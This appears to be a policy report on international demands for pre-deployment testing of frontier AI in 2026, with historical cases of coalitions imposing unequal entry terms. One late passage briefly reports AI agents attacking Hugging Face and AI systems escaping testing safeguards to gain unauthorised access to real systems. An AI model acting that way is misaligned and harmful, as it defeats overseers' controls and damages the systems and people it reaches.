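### Demanding mandatory testing from everyone

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, made the broadest public demand for testing when they launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. The official text, on the Finnish president's site, asks companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". It also calls for qualified evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks.

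The leaders also asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation". That last request addresses Nsengiyumva's complaint, at least in principle. They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

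The leaders addressed the demand for mandatory testing to companies, although only a government can make testing compulsory. None of them promised to pass a law. The text also doesn't specify how long before release the tests should happen or what should follow a bad result. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding and sets no technical thresholds. It would therefore be a very loose testing condition, though it is strict about whether developers have a choice, which is where the founders are weakest.

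Accounts of who signed differ slightly. The list on the Finnish president's site has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission:

- the Nordic and Baltic states of Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia and Norway;
- Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain;
- Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa;
- Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

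Finland's president and prime minister both signed, making 21 names without the Commission's, which may be why Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later. France, the United States, China, Britain, India and Brazil were not on the list at the launch. Five of the Network's ten members had signed: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union (through the Commission).

The Call applies to companies in every state, so its demands on American developers are the same ones a coalition might make of developers in a candidate state. Its signatories are in a good position to make these demands, because most of them have no frontier developer whose models could have gone untested.

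An American official could reply that these governments give up very little by demanding tests. If governments made testing compulsory, the delays and expense would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies, while Iceland or Moldova would get safer models. This is a fair point about incentives, but it doesn't affect whether the tests are needed. It applies less to EU members, which have already accepted binding duties for any developer that might emerge in their own countries.

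Støre said that concerns raised by AI companies' own representatives had prompted the initiative, and he compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders and effective safeguards therefore need international cooperation (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Neither gave the founders' conduct as a reason.

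The American government rejected the approach within days. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). A demand on the founders has little effect if the more important one refuses to discuss it, so some governments looked for progress that did not require American agreement.

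### Testing without the American government

President Macron hosted leaders and AI executives in Paris on 9 November. They signed a declaration that the Élysée calls the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch government published as the Paris Declaration. It cites the September Call approvingly, but its demands are more modest.

The signatories committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", with oversight by national authorities and credible, independent third-party evaluation. They also committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused on cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse and on loss of control. The American list of June 2025 does not include loss of control.

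But the text does not require a test before release. The standards are those that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, so if a government has not set or recognised any, its companies have nothing to comply with. The developers' own promise has even more conditions. They will support evaluation by qualified outsiders where this is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets an outside group examine some of its models could arguably keep this promise without changing anything.

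Other parts are firmer. Developers will install mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories agreed to publish the findings of their evaluations, apart from sensitive ones, in a standard format that allows comparison. They also agreed to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and protocols. If they do this, a candidate government with few experts could borrow methods instead of inventing them and compare a founder's published results with its own, neither of which it can do with Washington's classified benchmark and paused reports.

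Government.nl lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia) as signatories as of 10 November. The copy in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and adds the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. It also leaves verification out of the signatories' urgent priorities, whereas the French and Dutch copies include it. The Canadian page describes the statement as still being updated, so these may just be different drafts.

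The American and Chinese governments were absent from both lists, as were Google, Meta and xAI. In Paris, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft accepted a degree of outside evaluation that their own government had not signed up to. This weakens a founder's possible argument that its companies would never tolerate an international testing commitment, though the commitment these companies accepted was soft. It was soft for governments too, since Britain could sign without passing a law because the declaration lets each country's authorities decide what the standards are.

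States without their own testers could also share a testing hub. Nsengiyumva said Rwanda's National AI Agency was ready to host testing for the region and help other African countries learn to evaluate advanced systems independently. A shared hub would lower C in the earlier inequality. In the weak-threat case, where complying gained the candidate 2 units and cost 3, halving the cost would be enough to make it comply. The political part of the cost should also be low for most African states, because they have no frontier developer that would lobby against the tests.

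A hub would be useful even to a state that never joined a coalition. Nsengiyumva argued that countries should not just trust that systems developed elsewhere will work safely for them, because their populations and conditions differ. Cyber testing in Washington would not reveal, for example, that a model gives dangerous medical advice in Kinyarwanda. A hub could check this once the model was on sale. Testing before release would be much harder, because the hub would need early access from the developer, and even Britain's institute briefly lost that access in September.

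### The American-led group that does not ask for testing

Pax Silica, the coalition the United States has actually built, is about supply chains. The State Department initiative began in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel as its first partners, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). By June 2026 it included 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan. Both founders discussed in this report belong to it.

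The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* does not mention testing AI models. It lists frontier models, along with chips, minerals and energy, among the technologies on which partners might cooperate. It also calls trustworthy systems essential to security, but offers no way to tell whether a system is trustworthy.

A state that joins also agrees to reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers and to strengthen its screening of foreign investment. It supports coordinated action against dumping and other market distortions, and cooperation to protect sensitive technology from outside access. In return, the partners will "endeavor to provide access" to the full range of AI technology. The language is mostly about beliefs and intentions, so a government could sign without changing a law.

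The declaration may not contain every term. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes a hub-and-spoke model in which the United States also makes separate agreements with individual partners. One of these agreements could include a testing clause, and a candidate would want to know whether its neighbour got an easier deal.

The newest addition is the San Francisco Declaration, which the State Department announced on 15 November 2026. Its first signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology that could threaten national security, and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that the industry needs. They also agreed to set up working groups on innovation policy, AI deployment, supply chains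 and security, according to UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration*. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

Neither VOA nor UA.News mentions model testing in its account of the San Francisco Declaration. The security working group could take up testing later, but stolen chips and smuggled models are a different problem from a model that helps someone build a weapon. Candidates have little reason to complain of a double standard in the terms Pax Silica does set, because the United States already restricts its own exports of advanced chips and wants its partners to protect the same technology.

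Membership of Pax Silica has not matched states' records on testing. Canada has a testing institute, belongs to the Network and signed both the September Call and the Paris Declaration, yet Bean reports criticism that Pax Silica leaves it out. Kazakhstan, which is not in the Network, was already a member in June, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). This is unsurprising for a group concerned with minerals and chips. Still, a government deciding whether to fund a testing institute could see that states have not so far needed one to join Washington's main AI coalition.

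The reward is also uncertain. Bean supports the initiative but found few tangible outcomes by the summer of 2026, and warned that it would be undercut if its partners saw no clear benefits. A testing condition would probably persuade very few members to test while they are still waiting for those benefits.

### Chinese objections and the Shanghai organisation

Chinese officials have been the most direct critics of American-led groupings. When the Security Council discussed AI in September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked forming "exclusive small circles" in technology and forcing countries to pick sides. The Irish Times took this as a reference to Pax Silica. After the San Francisco Declaration, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed groups. The State Department has said Pax Silica is not meant to isolate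 any one country.

China's foreign ministry also objected sharply to the idea that democracies should set the pace. On 14 September it rebuked an essay Dario Amodei had published that month, which described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, argues that China wants an equal role when states set the standards.

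China's complaint is about who is allowed to join. It would still apply if American developers had to submit every model for testing and Congress had set the pass mark in law. A coalition could partly answer the complaint by admitting any state, including China, that met a published testing standard, but a condition written for allies would not answer it, however strictly the founders followed it.

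China has founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, signed the agreement to establish it there on 16 July 2026. WAICO will promote international cooperation and aim to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls the agreement a treaty, which makes WAICO more formal than anything the founders have created for AI.

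WAICO has clear attractions for a state that rejects the founders' terms. President Xi Jinping presented it as answering the call of the Global South and uniting the international community. He also offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars (InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026)). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and told the conference the next day that neither a handful of countries nor a handful of companies could govern AI, and that every nation needed a seat at the table (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

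China's language suggests open membership, but Xinhua, the state news agency, gives no membership rules in either of its reports, so it is unclear whether any state can join by signing or whether existing members must agree. Xinhua also does not mention any duty to test models. If there is none, a government could join WAICO without building a testing institute or showing its companies' models to anyone.

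What it would get in return is less clear. WAICO can offer training and a voice, but not the American models and chips that might make a founder's coalition worth joining. China can supply some hardware, and Huawei showed a system for training large models at the same Shanghai conference. For a state with no frontier developer and little hope of buying many advanced American chips, the Chinese offer may be better even before testing is considered. In the earlier notation, a credible alternative lowers B, because the candidate loses less by staying out.

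### Washington and Beijing discuss testing

The American government has also prepared to discuss testing with China, its main rival. In a speech on 10 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the exchange was to be part of a new dialogue on "superintelligence". Bessent wanted a relationship with China built on "balance and reciprocity".

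The significance of this is limited, because exchanging methods is much less sensitive than handing over a model. Trump had also said in September that he would rather not integrate with China on AI because the United States was "leading by a lot". The two governments agreed that month on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working in mid-November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent announced they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This commitment is useful, but it concerns how armed forces use AI and would not require anybody to test a new model.

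Even so, the planned exchange matters to candidates because Bessent attached no entry condition to it, so neither side has to prove first that its testing is good enough. China gets the conversation because it builds models that could threaten the United States. A smaller state might conclude that Washington negotiates over testing with strong countries and would require it only of weak ones, though it can't prove this yet because no such requirement exists.

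The exchange could also help a future coalition. If American and Chinese testers agreed on how to run even one kind of test, the coalition could base its testing condition on that method, and candidates could not easily dismiss the condition as a tool of one bloc.

### Why signatures do not reveal motives

The table shows which texts and groups twelve states had joined. It uses the September Call's launch list, the Dutch list for the Paris Declaration, the June membership of Pax Silica, and the first signatories of the San Francisco Declaration. Xinhua named only six of WAICO's 29 founders, so a state marked "not named" in the last column may still be a founder.

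| State | September Call | Paris Declaration | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | WAICO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| China | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not named |
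| Finland | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not named |
| Norway | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not named |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not named |
| South Africa | Yes | No | No | No | Not named |
| India | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Indonesia | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Many governments responded in several ways at once. Singapore signed a demand for mandatory testing and runs its own tests on models, but it was also one of the first partners in Pax Silica. Joining a group that has no testing condition is therefore poor evidence that a state wants to avoid tests.

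Kazakhstan's choices are harder still to interpret. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership in creating WAICO in July and signed the Call for mandatory testing in September. Kazakhstan was a member of Pax Silica throughout. Its government may care deeply about testing, or it may be indifferent to it and want good relations with both Washington and Beijing.

A missing signature is no easier to interpret. India did not sign the Call at its launch. It might have objected to a founder's double standard, but it might equally have disliked a text drafted by two European governments, or worried about annoying Washington. Nine more countries signed soon afterwards, so an absence at the launch can also mean that a government needed more time. The United States and China were also absent, for different reasons. The Irish Times notes that Beijing, unlike Washington, accepts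 international oversight of AI within the UN framework.

Officials' explanations are limited evidence of what their governments privately believe, because they are also addressed to allies and investors. A government that relies on American chips has good reason to keep quiet about American hypocrisy even if it resents it, and China has reason to criticise American groupings whether or not it minds their terms.

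Timing could provide better evidence if a founder cut its testing and candidates then changed their behaviour while the danger and the rewards stayed the same. Nothing like that happened in 2026. In the weeks before the Call, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Amodei published his essay and Anthropic withheld a model from British testers. Any of these could have led a government to sign. The leaders cited AI systems that had escaped their testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, but did not mention the testing regimes of the United States or Britain.

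## Case histories: entry terms that founders did not meet themselves

The AI groupings of 2026 have a short record, so the four cases below come from older coalitions. In each, founders asked newcomers for something that some or all of the founders did not do themselves. Most candidates accepted the term, some after bargaining it down, and a few complained that it was unfair. The complaints seldom decided the outcome, which depended more on what the candidate had to offer and how badly it wanted to join.

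### Missiles that newcomers had to give up

The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987 as an informal arrangement among states that limit their exports of missiles and missile technology. Its members apply a "strong presumption" against selling any rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, which argues for looser rules, traces both numbers to a 1983 Pentagon working group. A weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms, and 300 kilometres was roughly the shortest range that would interest military planners in Korea.

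The Missile Technology Control Regime restricts its members' exports but not their own arsenals. Three of its seven founders, the United States, Britain and France, had nuclear missiles and kept them. On 27 September 1993 the Clinton administration set a stricter rule for newcomers. According to the White House's *Nonproliferation And Export Control Policy* (1993), the United States would support new members that enforced export controls and agreed to "abandon offensive ballistic missile programs". The published text contains no exemption, but Wagner (2001), in *S. Korea, U.S. Agree on Missile Guidelines, MTCR Membership*, explains that in practice the United States exempted states with recognised nuclear weapons. Because the regime decides by consensus, the US policy became an entry term for new members.

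The administration had a practical reason for it. Bertsch and Zaborsky report in *Bringing Ukraine Into the MTCR* that membership had roughly quadrupled and that some governments were joining to get bigger missiles and better technology from their new partners. Washington could refuse candidates with its vote alone, while rewriting the rules on trade between members would have required agreement among more than two dozen governments.

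The exemption also followed a distinction that most states had already accepted in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states. A founder that exempted itself from AI testing would have no such treaty to cite. The MTCR's founders made little pretence of equality. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, writes that they meant the regime to be discriminatory and to require good behaviour of states that wanted to join. Moscow and Beijing at first saw themselves as its targets.

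States with little to lose complied with the entry terms. Argentina and South Africa gave up early-stage programmes for space rockets, which use nearly the same technology as ballistic missiles. Brazil's programme was further along, and the United States let Brazil keep it. Hungary and Turkey had nothing that worried the United States. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* (2021) records that Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed their ballistic missiles partly to improve their chances of joining, and both joined in 1998.

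Complying did not guarantee admission. The Clinton administration had pressed Slovakia to destroy its Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, citing both the regime and a 1987 treaty that banned them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). Slovakia finished destroying them on 27 October 2000 with American money, according to the association's *Slovakia Completes Destruction of SS-23s* (2000). Twenty years later, Slovakia was still not a member of the regime.

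### What Ukraine and South Korea won

Ukraine was the first candidate that stood to lose a lot by joining. It had inherited Scuds, Soviet ballistic missiles with a range of about 300 kilometres, and the Yuzhmash plant, the largest missile factory in the Soviet Union. Yuzhmash had shrunk from 52,000 workers in 1991 to 34,000 in early 1996. Its former director, Leonid Kuchma, was now Ukraine's president.

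Bertsch and Zaborsky list the government's five objections to the American term. It said that the MTCR was an export arrangement and not a disarmament treaty, that Ukraine might need the missiles for its defence, that the demand was discriminatory because it did not apply to every member, that other members had not backed it, and that the missile industry could not afford it. One of the five was about the double standard, and two were about the effect of complying on Ukraine's defence and industry. Ukraine had also just given up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and one diplomat asked whether the Americans would next want its machine guns.

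The United States offered Ukraine access to the market for satellite launches. A 1996 agreement let Ukraine sell up to five launches to geostationary orbit by the end of 2001, with eleven more through Sea Launch, a Boeing-led venture. This may have weakened the US bargaining position, because Ukraine received part of the reward without giving up its missiles. Bertsch and Zaborsky still thought in 1997 that the United States was unlikely to let Ukraine in before it gave them up.

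Ukrainian President Leonid Kuchma said that Ukraine would have the missiles "regardless of the opinion of this or that country", AP reported, three days before Secretary of State Madeleine Albright was due in Kyiv. On 6 March 1998, Albright announced that the United States would still support Ukraine's entry to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Diamond (1998) reports in *U.S., Ukraine Sign Nuclear Accord, Agree on MTCR Accession* that Ukraine could keep its Scuds until they wore out and did not have to rule out building short-range missiles later. As part of the same package, Ukraine ended its nuclear trade with Iran, including a $45 million turbine for the reactor at Bushehr.

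This looks much more like a trade than a concession to an argument about fairness. The United States wanted to delay the Iranian reactor, and Ukraine could help. The complaint of discrimination was years old and had not changed the US position. It may have made the exception easier to defend, but nothing in the public account suggests that it was the reason.

South Korea is often called an exception too, though it was a smaller one. In a 1979 agreement with the United States, Seoul had accepted a 180-kilometre limit on its missiles in return for American technology. The Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States thought that Seoul wanted to join the regime partly to escape that limit and build missiles that could reach all of North Korea, and partly to gain access to other members' rocket technology. On 17 January 2001, after five years of talks, South Korea announced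 a limit of 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload, and the United States backed its membership the same day. This loosened the bilateral agreement but left the regime's entry term more or less intact, and the U.S. Department of State's *S. Korea's New Missile Guidelines Balance Security, Non-Proliferation* (2001) stressed that the new limit stayed within the regime's threshold.

The larger change came after South Korea had joined. In October 2012 the two governments raised the limit to 800 kilometres, well past the threshold that newcomers were supposed to respect. Davenport, in *South Korea Extends Missile Range*, quotes a State Department official who said this had no implications for other countries' exports. That was true but did not address the American term, which had always concerned what newcomers possessed. Michael Elleman, a former UN weapons inspector, called the damage to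 the regime "troublesome" but said nobody should overestimate it. North Korea's foreign ministry was hardly a neutral critic, but its claim that the United States had "discarded its mask" shows that founders' double standards are useful to states that never meant to comply.

India joined in June 2016 while developing its own ballistic missiles, some with close to intercontinental range. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state, so under the American policy as usually stated, it should have had to give them up. China applied in 2004, and members rejected it because they worried that Chinese firms were still supplying countries such as North Korea. The regime therefore enforced its condition on exports against a major power, but not its condition on possession against India. Only Bulgaria, India and South Korea have joined since 1998, according to the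 Arms Control Association's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*.

### A founder rereads the rules on drones

The drone dispute is about the export guidelines, which every member accepts, and it more closely resembles a founder loosening its own testing. The guidelines treat large drones like ballistic missiles. In 2017 the United States began asking its partners to relax this rule for slower drones. It revised the proposal several times in response to their comments, but they did not agree. On 24 July 2020 the White House announced that the United States would use its "national discretion" to treat drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres per hour as less sensitive items. It argued that the old standard gave countries outside the regime an unfair advantage and hurt American industry, and it invited the other members to follow.

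The Biden administration kept the change and went further in January 2025, giving officials more discretion to approve transfers of any large missile or drone to certain partners, according to CSIS. In September 2025 the Trump administration said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, cites a Reuters report that this could allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9s, a large armed drone, to Saudi Arabia. An American official told Reuters that the aim was to be the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China".

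The United States did not break the regime's rules, because each member decides on its own exports. The rules were also vague, which made the change easier to justify, as Franck would have expected. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) reports a warning by Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, that relaxing controls on drones could help justify relaxing them on conventionally armed missiles. CSIS would welcome that, and argues that strict controls had already pushed allies to build their own drones or buy Chinese ones.

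No member has left over the drone changes, and the regime still had 35 members in 2025. It is struggling, though, and American conduct is only part of the reason. SIPRI (2022) describes a fragile consensus upset by geopolitical events, most seriously by Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because one member had attacked another.

### Minority rights in the European Union's eastern enlargement

In June 1993 the leaders of the European Union met in Copenhagen and set the political conditions for new members, including "respect for and protection of minorities". EU law did not require the same of existing members. France has never signed the Council of Europe's 1995 convention on national minorities, which the European Commission used to assess candidates, and Greece has signed but not ratified it. The EU's founding values did not mention the rights of persons belonging to minorities until the Lisbon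 Treaty took effect in 2009, five years after the first eastern enlargement.

The condition helped change Latvian law. Many Russian speakers who had settled in Latvia in Soviet times had no citizenship, and the law let them apply for it only in stages, according to age. Under pressure from the EU and other European organisations, parliament removed the stages, and voters upheld the change in a referendum in October 1998. Judith Kelley, in *Ethnic Politics in Europe* (2004), compared several such disputes and found that persuasion alone rarely changed policy when a government faced strong opposition at home, but the prospect of membership often did. However, the EU enforced only the parts of the condition it cared about most, and it admitted Latvia in 2004, a year before the country ratified the minorities convention.

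People noticed the double standard. In 2002 the Open Society Institute, which was monitoring minority protection in the candidate states, added case studies of Muslims and Roma in five existing members, including France and Germany. No candidate refused to join over the disparity, and the existing members did not change their laws to match what they asked of candidates. Membership was valuable enough that a government could find the demand hypocritical and still meet it.

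Böhmelt and Freyburg (2013), in *The temporal dimension of the credibility of EU conditionality*, examined how candidates' compliance with EU law changed as membership became more or less likely between 1998 and 2009. The study's web appendix lists 101 observations, each with a degree of compliance and an estimated probability of accession, which ranged from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.51. They also accounted for the candidate's wealth, political and economic freedom, domestic obstacles to change, and whether the country holding the EU's rotating presidency favoured enlargement. Their statistical method allows the effect of probability on compliance to rise and fall across the range.

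That flexibility matters because a high probability of accession may mean either that the EU keeps its promises to states that comply, which encourages compliance, or that it will admit the candidate whatever the candidate does, which discourages compliance. The measure records only the chance of joining, so it cannot separate the two. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, reviewing this study among many others, conclude that credibility stands out as the crucial condition for compliance before accession. They also think a lack of credibility explains the EU's weaker results in south-eastern Europe.

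Freyburg and Richter argue that candidates for EU membership listen to individual member states as well as to the EU's official decisions, and that a government can weaken the EU's credibility by contradicting its official line. In a testing coalition, a remark from the White House could easily outweigh a published admission rule in the same way. The evidence on minority rights is thin. Parkhouse (2014) notes in *Does Speed Matter* that studies were scarce and largely limited to Central and Eastern Europe.

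The EU had less influence over candidates once they became members. In 2009, five years after joining, Slovakia passed a language law that allowed fines for breaking the rules on using Slovak, and its Hungarian minority protested. According to Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, new members mostly kept obeying ordinary EU law because the EU could credibly enforce it, but the threat of sanctions over democratic standards was not credible. Before the EU can suspend a member's voting rights, all the other governments must agree that the member is in serious and persistent breach, so Hungary and Poland could protect each other for years. Minority protection was even harder to enforce than democracy because the old members had never accepted the standard themselves.

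### Shell companies and the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), created by the G7 in 1989, sets the world's standards against money laundering. A state that wants to join accepts its recommendations and undergoes a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries judge its laws and how well they work. The FATF also puts pressure on states that have not applied. In June 2000 it published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, including the Bahamas, Panama and Russia, and banks became wary of dealing with them. Russia reformed its laws, came off the list in 2002 and joined in 2003.

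One FATF recommendation requires that the authorities can find out who really owns a company. Otherwise a criminal can hide money in a shell company, which exists only on paper. To see whether this worked, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J. C. Sharman ran the field experiment described in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company discreetly, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. They varied the messages at random. Some appeared to come from low-risk countries such as Norway, others suggested corruption or terrorist financing, and others mentioned the FATF's rules or offered extra money to avoid them.

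Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules significantly more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the rules did not make firms more likely to follow them, and offering a premium made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

The researchers did not go through with the purchases, so some firms might have asked for documents later, and a firm that never replied may have been quietly refusing. These problems would reverse the comparison only if they were much worse in rich countries than in tax havens, which seems unlikely. Some of the firms that complied least were in the states that had written the standard, while compliance was better in small states that had faced blacklisting.

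In December 2016 the FATF's evaluators rated the United States non-compliant, the lowest possible grade, on the transparency of company ownership. Congress responded with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, and from January 2024 most small companies had to report their real owners to the Treasury. The FATF raised the grade to largely compliant in March 2024. A year later the Treasury wrote a double standard into the rule by exempting every company formed in the United States while keeping the duty for foreign companies registered to do business there. The 2024 upgrade rested on the duty that the Treasury then removed for American companies, so an evaluation that ignored the change would reveal little about American practice.

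The FATF put Turkey on its list of countries under increased monitoring in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, though both had been members for decades. It has never put the United States on such a list, despite the country's failing grade on ownership. The evaluations could embarrass a powerful founder and probably helped the law pass Congress, but they could not make a later government keep it.

Small financial centres objected to this kind of treatment, most effectively in a parallel dispute over tax, which Sharman describes in *Havens in a Storm* (2006). In 2000 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, threatened to act against havens that refused to share tax information. The havens answered that members such as Switzerland and Luxembourg had not accepted the same rules, and asked for a "level playing field". In 2001 the OECD conceded that it would not act against havens before acting against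 members in the same position. The complaint worked partly because the new Bush administration also had doubts about the project, which gave the havens an ally among the founders. The complaint was also easy to check because it named specific members and a specific rule.

### China's terms at the World Trade Organization

China applied to rejoin the world trade system in 1986 and became a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 11 December 2001. The founding agreement lets a newcomer join "on terms to be agreed between it and the WTO", which in practice means terms that existing members will accept. China's accession protocol has many of what lawyers call "WTO-plus" obligations, meaning ones that go beyond the ordinary agreements.

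When China joined the WTO, it promised to abolish export duties on everything except 84 listed products, although WTO rules don't forbid these duties and most members are free to charge them. It also gave up protections that members normally have. For 12 years, any member could restrict Chinese imports that caused "market disruption", which was easier to show than the "serious injury" required for imports from other members. For 15 years, members could calculate anti-dumping duties on Chinese goods without using Chinese prices. China also had to accept yearly reviews of its compliance.

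The founders deliberately put this double standard in writing. They had a reason specific to China, where the state controlled much of the economy and could set prices. That reason justifies the special anti-dumping method fairly well, but it does much less to explain why China may not tax its exports when a market economy may.

China accepted the terms for several reasons. Each year the US Congress could vote on whether to keep ordinary tariffs for Chinese goods, and membership came with an end to that vote. Membership also let China challenge other members' trade barriers before independent judges. Nicholas Lardy's *Integrating China into the Global Economy* (2002) describes leaders who used the outside commitments to push through reforms that state firms and ministries resisted.

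China's entry terms held better than those in any of the other cases, because other members could sue. In 2009 the United States used the special import rule to put a 35% tariff on Chinese tyres, and the WTO's judges upheld it. The judges ruled against China's export duties on raw materials in 2012 and on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, in 2014. They also held that China could not defend these duties under the general exceptions for conservation and health, which other members can invoke for most trade measures. China removed the duties on rare earths in 2015.

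China objected more forcefully after it joined. When the 15 years ended in December 2016, it brought cases against the European Union and the United States for still using the special method to set anti-dumping duties. It later let the EU case lapse. The founders' own conduct then got worse. From 2017 the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeal body, which stopped working in December 2019. In 2020 a panel found that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules. China stayed, presumably because the rules still protected most of its trade.

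### Why candidates accepted unequal terms

| Case | What entrants had to do | How founders fell short | Did candidates object? | Did the term hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTCR | Give up offensive ballistic missiles | Nuclear founders kept theirs, and the United States later loosened its drone rules | Yes, Ukraine openly | Partly: firm for weak candidates, waived for Ukraine, not applied to India |
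| EU | Protect minorities | No equal duty on members | Little effect before entry | Mostly before entry, weakly afterwards |
| FATF | Pass an evaluation, including on company ownership | Firms in founder states ignored the rule, and the United States dropped most ownership reporting | Yes, by small financial centres in the related tax dispute | On paper more than in practice |
| WTO | Accept duties beyond the ordinary agreements | Members never owed them | Mainly after entry | Yes, through the courts |

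Judged by the earlier inequality, (p − q)B > C, the founders' failings explain few of the differences between the cases. China and the eastern Europeans faced a very large benefit (B) and almost no chance of getting in without complying (q). Ukraine faced a high cost (C) and had reason to think q was not zero, and it did well by holding out. Suppose that B is 10, C is 8 and p, the chance of entry after complying, is 0.9. Complying is then worth 1 (0.9 × 10 − 8) and holding out is worth 10q, so a candidate should refuse and wait if it thinks its chance of a waiver is better than one in ten.

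Ukraine's success could also have raised q for everyone after it, making the founder's next demand harder to enforce. The evidence is mixed. South Korea settled in 2001 for a limit at the threshold, even though Ukraine had got better terms three years earlier. India joined on easier terms, but by then its size and importance to Washington could explain that without any precedent.

For the FATF, B in the formula must also include the losses a state avoids by staying off the blacklist, because most of the FATF's pressure comes from the threat of being listed. A small financial centre can comply just to avoid those losses, whatever firms in Delaware do. But the experiment shows that if the founder's own firms will sell an anonymous company, a criminal can go to them, and the Cayman Islands' compliance protects the world much less than it should.

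That makes the FATF the closest match to AI testing. In both, governments set the rules, private companies bear most of the burden, and many of the most important companies are in the United States. Laws can also be strict on paper but weakly applied. Outsiders can check company-formation firms by writing to them, and could probe a released model's safeguards in a similar way. They could not probe an unreleased model, so a testing coalition would depend more than the FATF does on access to models and on honest reports.

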